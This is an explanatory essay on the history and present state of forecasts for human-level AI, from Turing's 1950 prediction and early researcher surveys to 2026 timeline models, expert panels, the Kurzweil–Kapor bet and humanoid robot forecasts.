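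Turing's figure was a forecast, not a pass mark, because the test compares the machine's score with the man's in the original game. If the man misleads interrogators in 40 games out of 100, a machine that misleads them in 30 fulfils the forecast but fails the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, and treats the percentage and the time limit as adjustable. Many writers treat the forecast as the pass mark. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), for example, lists Turing as having predicted that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2000.

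The forecast did not come true by its deadline. Around 2000, simple questions were enough to expose every program in the Loebner competition as a machine. Some programs did better in one-off events: PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and Eugene Goostman fooled 33% in 2014. But these trials were very small. With 30 judges, for instance, 10 wrong verdicts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 50% for the share of judges fooled.

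Jones and Bergen released the first solid evidence from three-party games in 2025. LLaMa-3.1 with a persona won 45% of its games against the undergraduates, its harder opponents, and the lower bound of the confidence interval (36%) is still above Turing's figure. Meta released that model in July 2024, so a good enough machine existed about 24 years after Turing's date. One may have existed a little earlier, since bots passed in 40% of their two-party online games in 2023.

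Turing also expected about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to be enough. The version of LLaMa-3.1 that Jones and Bergen tested has 405 billion weights. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. A smaller program might succeed, but nobody had written one by 2000, when an ordinary home computer could already store 10⁹ digits.

Turing gave a much later date for a harder test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing said it would take at least 100 years, which means 2052 at the earliest.

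### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960. The forecast was wrong whichever date is used, and robots still can't do all the housework in 2026.

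Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it less clear that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. But he was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, which holds even when machines are better at everything. Suppose the couple's assistant does invoices ten times as fast as an owner and cooks twice as fast. If it doesn't have time for both, it should do the invoices and leave the cooking to her. So the context shows that Simon didn't expect people to run out of work, but it doesn't make his claim about what machines would be able to do any less mistaken.

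The most notorious forecast of the period may not be genuine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself, and reach genius level a few months later. (Muehlhauser's copy of the quotation differs slightly, and has the machine "able to" educate itself.)

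Minsky denied having said this. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The article contains errors that give good reason to believe him. It misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, calls Turing "Ronald", and claims that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

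If the words were Minsky's, his forecast had failed by 1978. It is fairer to judge him on what he published in 1967, when he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that was wrong too. Minsky later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. That range is so wide that almost nothing could prove it wrong, and Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing it before 1981.

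The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts show how one person's expectations changed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for machines that would rapidly improve themselves. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. None of these machines had appeared by the dates he gave.

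Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications gave no date, and suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one down. The famous failed forecasts may therefore poorly represent what the field believed.

### Surveys of researchers

A survey partly solves this problem by asking people who wouldn't otherwise publish a date. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose between 20 and 50, and 42% chose more than 50. *Michie and overoptimism*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022. The respondents seem to have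 had only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up.

The poll's median forecast was too early, but the 42% of respondents who chose more than 50 years were right. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, scored only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of a well-educated adult's abilities. Darrach reported that many AI researchers said they needed only 15 years, but at most 27% of respondents could have agreed.

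In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates are still to come, but the experts also picked the kinds of research they thought would contribute most. According to Clark (2017), 47.9% chose cognitive science, 39.6% artificial neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware and 35.5% large datasets. So far that order seems nearly backwards, since the most capable machines of 2026 are neural networks trained on huge datasets with very fast hardware.

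Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked the main question in two ways, each to different respondents.

- High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

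Both versions were about what would be feasible rather than what businesses would adopt. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that did every one of a bookkeeper's tasks better and more cheaply could do the bookkeeper's job. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the respondents put it 69 years later. One likely reason is that "task" suggests something small and well defined, such as reconciling a ledger, while "occupation" suggests a person responsible for a whole job. Another possible reason is that the respondents who got the occupation question had just considered particular jobs, including one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Nobody has established how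 much each reason contributes to the gap.

A year earlier, the answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164, so the dates had moved 13 and 48 years closer. In 2023, the researchers also gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could download a language model and train it further. Agents that finish a week's worth of software work can very likely do both already, so these forecasts were not too optimistic.

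### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this claim using 257 predictions that Singularity Institute researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. For example, a prediction made in 2000 that AI would arrive between 2020 and 2040 would count as 2030, or 30 years ahead.

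Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. The predictions do cluster in that range, but almost two thirds fell outside it. They found no support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

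Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's, but this rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for experts. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so an expert who gave an argument counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and counted the predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead, a wider band than before.

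| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they now look quite different. People working on AGI were much more hopeful than other AI researchers, perhaps because hopeful people choose that work. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but maintained that experts are poor at predicting AI, because they contradict one another, have often been wrong and get little of the feedback that builds expertise.

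Another of the original arguments is weaker than it looks, because only a prediction with an early date can have failed already. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that 15 failed predictions had much the same spread as the rest, and took this as a sign that newer forecasters were repeating old errors. But a 2005 prediction that AI would arrive in 2080 can't be among the failures yet, however bad the reasoning behind it was.

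The joke also implies that forecasts always stay the same distance ahead. AI Impacts (2015) found some support for this in an edited version of the data. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI was only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 had similar spreads. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a change to appear. The six earliest predictions were all more optimistic than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

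The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the forecasts and found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, so it includes almost no predictions from that period that AI was twenty years away. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, as one would expect if people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

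The joke that AI is always equally far away fits the surveys badly, though it fits Good's forecasts better. Michie's median forecast was 50 years ahead, Müller and Bostrom's was about 30 to 40, and the 2023 forecast for every task was 24. If the joke were right, the expected date would have moved about ten years later between the last two surveys. Instead it stayed in the 2040s, even though "every task" is a harder standard than "most human professions". But the forecast for the question about occupations was 93 years, so this comparison also depends heavily on the wording.

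### Judging new forecasts

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed has been wrong. That will still be true on the day before such a machine first appears, so the record doesn't show that the next forecast will be wrong too. The failures refute Simon's and Good's forecasts, but they are much weaker evidence against a later date given for different reasons.

Sceptics can also be wrong, as French partly was about the Turing test. Armstrong and Sotala recommend much wider margins of error on any date, and the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey supports this. Quoting only the 2047 date makes the researchers seem far more certain than they were.

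Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by grind, meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can predict grind fairly well, as when a company estimates when a video game will be ready, but insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. They took its age as a sign that a proof probably wasn't close. A forecaster who extends a trend in computing power or test scores therefore still needs to explain why a missing insight, such as a way to learn continually without forgetting, won't delay the machine.

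Forecasters who make short-term predictions can find out where they are wrong before the date of their main forecast. They also need to define the event they are predicting. The couple can't plan around a forecast of AGI by 2030 unless they know whether the forecaster's definition of AGI includes physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

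## Current forecasts and what each one predicts

Forecasts made in 2026 put the arrival of very capable AI anywhere from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of this spread reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different machines. One group is predicting software that could replace the researchers at an AI company, and another is predicting software that outperforms good professionals in every desk job at an affordable price. A well-known forecasting question also requires the machine to build a model car and pass for human.

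### Desk work

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which regularly updates its forecasts of AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives forecasts for two machines. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a system that an AI company would rather rely on alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work. All the authors think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

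The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher compares AI alone with people alone, so a company that had one might still do better by combining AI with people. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

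Some of the same people wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They later explained that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely for AGI when they published it, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still give it only a 20% chance, if every other year gets a smaller one.

Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

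A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gives much later dates. It includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. The question concerned an AI system that meets three conditions:

- Customers can buy it.
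- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The panel predicted when more than half of its members would agree that such a system exists. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

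That assumption makes the dates sound earlier than the experts' overall view. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it happens this century and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The typical expert would therefore consider it an even bet only at some date between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because the figures are medians of many people's answers.)

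### Passing for human

Metaculus is a website where users make predictions and revise them whenever they like. One of its questions asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. A single system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to expose it and the players can exchange text, images and audio.
- With suitable robot hardware, it follows instructions written for people to assemble a complicated model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari.
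- It gets at least 75% right in every subject of a broad academic exam, and 90% on average.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

Some models can prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't, so they should have little trouble with the exam and the programming problems. The question remains open because the Turing test and the model car are harder. Chatbots have passed only much shorter Turing tests, and GPT-6 Astra struggled even to fit a puzzle piece into its recess.

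A question with several conditions has the date of whichever condition takes longest:

T = max(T_test, T_car, T_exam, T_programming)

Suppose that by the end of 2029, a system has a 99% chance of meeting the exam condition, a 99% chance of meeting the programming condition, a 60% chance of assembling the car and a 50% chance of passing the Turing test. If these chances are independent, the chance of meeting all four conditions is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 29%. Without the Turing test, it would be about 59%. Even if the conditions tend to be met together, the chance of meeting all four can't be higher than the 50% chance of passing the Turing test.

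The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor depends entirely on human-likeness. In 2002 Kurzweil bet $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet the same amount that none would. The winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice. Three judges each interview the computer and three people online, for two hours apiece, and rank all four by how human they seem. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

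If each judge independently takes the computer for a human with probability p, it convinces at least two of them with probability

3p² − 2p³

A machine that fooled 30% of judges, the rate in Turing's forecast for 2000, would pass this part of the test only about 22% of the time, while one that fooled 80% would pass about 90% of the time. No computer has won the bet for Kurzweil yet, and neither side can be sure of winning. Judges with two hours can ask for far more than small talk, but most people in 2002 would have found today's chatbots implausible.

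A human-likeness condition can also delay a forecast date for reasons that have little to do with how capable machines are. Someone has to recruit the judges and run the test. AI companies also have little commercial reason to train a model to hide its knowledge for two hours, especially now that several laws require them to disclose that their products are AI. Even if TED-AI arrived in 2028 and did all the world's white-collar work, the Metaculus question could still be open in 2035 because nobody had prepared a system to pass as human.

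### Robots

Many forecasts about robots predict how many will be made rather than what they will be able to do. Губайловский reports in *Будет ли на Земле 1 миллиард роботов-гуманоидов к 2050 году* that Morgan Stanley analysts expect almost a billion humanoid robots by 2050. If a million were in use in 2030, their number would have to grow by about 41% a year for two decades. In July 2024, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025, and that he hoped to make large numbers for other companies in 2026. Tesla could meet that schedule even if its robots couldn't do a household task such as cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen.

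In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions on his website about what robots would be able to do. He expected a robot that can get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, to exist in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, to be sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and to be sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He also predicted generally available dexterous robot hands no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048.

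Brooks's predictions would be wrong only if robots arrived earlier than he says, whereas a company misses its target when they arrive late. Figure's 2026 trial in unfamiliar homes is therefore consistent with the date he gave for a laboratory robot, even though Figure's robot often failed and didn't have to climb stairs. He would be wrong if most people could afford a household robot before 2035. The Economist's November briefing is more hopeful about timing.

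Better evidence will come from the quarterly reports of Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids that became a public company in November. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects the reports to show how much demand there is and how the robots compare with human workers. The company's first disclosures describe robots that charge faster and work longer between charges, but they are still too expensive for many buyers, and price matters to the couple too. Neither Morgan Stanley's figure nor Musk's schedule gives a date when a robot will be able to clean their kitchen, and Brooks's dates for products start in 2030.

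### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Made | Target | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Trends, a model and judgement | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | The same | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Sentinel | By November 2026 | Superhuman AI | A forecasting group's estimate | About 2028, previously 2031 |
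| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that outdoes 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job | Survey | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if this century |
| Metaculus | Continually | One system that meets four conditions | Users' combined predictions | Open |
| Kurzweil and Kapor | 2002 | A computer that passes a long Turing test | Bet | Kurzweil says by 2029, Kapor says not |
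| Brooks | January 2018 | A robot that gets around almost any American home | Expert judgement | Laboratory 2026, affordable product 2035, at the earliest |
| Morgan Stanley | By 2026 | Number of humanoids | Market analysis | Almost a billion by 2050 |

These targets require different parts of what the couple want from their assistant.

| Target | A body | Learning after deployment | Social skill | Passing for human |
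|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | No | Not necessarily | A little | No |
| TED-AI | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Superhuman AI (Sentinel) | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | No |
| AI that outdoes professionals | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| Metaculus system | Yes | No | In conversation | Yes |
| Winner of Kurzweil's bet | No | No | In conversation | Yes |
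| Brooks's home robot | Yes | No | No | No |
| Morgan Stanley's humanoids | Yes | No | No | No |

"Probably" means that the target doesn't mention learning but would be hard to reach without it. An experienced bookkeeper knows which clients forget to send their receipts, and a machine that outdoes her has to learn this too, through notes or changes to its weights. An AI company can avoid much of this problem with a Superhuman AI Researcher, because it can retrain its own model whenever it likes.

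### How one forecast works

The AI Futures Project's simplest model predicts a less capable machine than either of those in its November forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and define it as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

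The model tracks uplift, u, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the extra speed is u − 1, which the model assumes grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's version has four steps.

1. Estimate today's uplift, u₀. He chose 2.
2. Estimate the time D in which u − 1 doubles. He chose 5 months.
3. Estimate the uplift u* that an Automated Coder would provide. He chose 20.
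4. Calculate how long the trend will take to get there:

t = D · log₂((u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)) = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
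| Today's uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |

The choice of endpoint affects the forecast least, because exponential growth soon makes up the extra growth needed to reach a higher one. The doubling time matters a great deal, because the predicted time to the endpoint is proportional to it. Today's uplift matters most when it is close to 1, because the trend has hardly started at that point.

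The evidence for these two inputs is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, which is probably an overestimate. The doubling time relies on similar reports. The staff's estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so u − 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose 5 partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

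The group's full model adds effects such as AI speeding up AI research. It can also use METR's time horizons or AI companies' revenue to estimate the capability an Automated Coder needs. Extrapolating revenue over long periods is risky. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extended one trend, in which revenue starts at about $20 billion and grows 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

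Kokotajlo took the similar dates from all three methods as a reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because he guessed the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs. His median date has also moved a lot. It went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and was November 2027 by August.

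### The November revision

The change in November came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

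Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling, on a multiplicative scale, is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched this speedup. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

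This procedure relies on a model that had just been badly wrong. The few simulations that got November right may have done so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. That is a good reason to put more weight on the simpler methods, and the authors' overall forecast does allow for dates later than February.

The result also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. METR's estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The estimate was 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models, and with that figure the same calculation gives an effect from AI of only about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

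### Why informed forecasters differ by two decades

The gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to the forecasts being about different systems. One company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher working internally, at enormous cost, years before a system that anyone can buy outdoes good professionals in every desk job. But TED-AI is at least as capable as the system in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so the forecasters must also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

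*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, or substantially help to, by 2040. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026. In the spring survey, which closed on 11 May, six months before METR's report, the median expert gave an even chance that AI would succeed by 2030 on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. Naam's estimate for September 2026 was already 26.7 hours.

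Forecasters have generally underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did better. AI company leaders were too optimistic, but what they expected within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months.

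AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this, since only one of the five prominent forecasts it had settled by September came true. The failures include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the ledger selects the most prominent predictions, and counting hits and misses doesn't distinguish a forecast that was three months early from one that was thirty years early. Todd's comparison is the better guide to how far off a date is likely to be, although 18 months of fast progress don't guarantee that the next 18 will be as fast.

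Forecasters also disagree about what test scores mean. Someone might expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes people useful. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Agents' low success rates on ordinary work at OpenAI support Erdil's caution, but one of those rates doubled between March and October, which supports Lifland.

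The disagreement that can do most to separate two dates is about whether acceleration compounds. Imagine two forecasters who agree that AI research now moves at twice its old pace, and that the remaining work would have taken 40 years at that old pace. One thinks the pace will stay at 2, so the work will take 20 years. The other thinks that better AI will keep speeding up research, so that the pace doubles every year. She needs the time t at which

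∫₀ᵗ 2 · 2ˣ dx = 40

which is about 3.9 years. They agree about everything today and still differ by 16 years. If only 10 years of work remained, their answers would be 5 years and about 2.2. Someone who expects compounding therefore gets an early date even if she thinks there is a very long way to go.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. It might not compound for long, because experiments need scarce computing power and some results take months however clever the researcher is. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a forecast for 2050 also depends on bottlenecks that may appear later. Even if AI research did take off, informed people disagree about whether automating it would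 transform the economy, which is why METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters.

Forecasters allow for unknown mistakes in different ways. In August, the three Automated Coder forecasters shared the same model and most of the same evidence, but their final dates were far apart.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
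|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland moved the model's dates later because the model might have unknown flaws and useful training data might run short. He had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model and thinks events have justified it. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. Their earliest dates are five months apart, and their latest are 40 years apart. On the larger panel, Murphy and colleagues found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half.

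The next year will test the early dates much more than the late ones. If, at the end of 2027, Anthropic still needs its human researchers and its pace is still about twice the old one, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the Superhuman AI Researcher, but someone who expected 2050 will have learned fairly little. If the pace has doubled again by then, the dates around 2050 will be very hard to defend.
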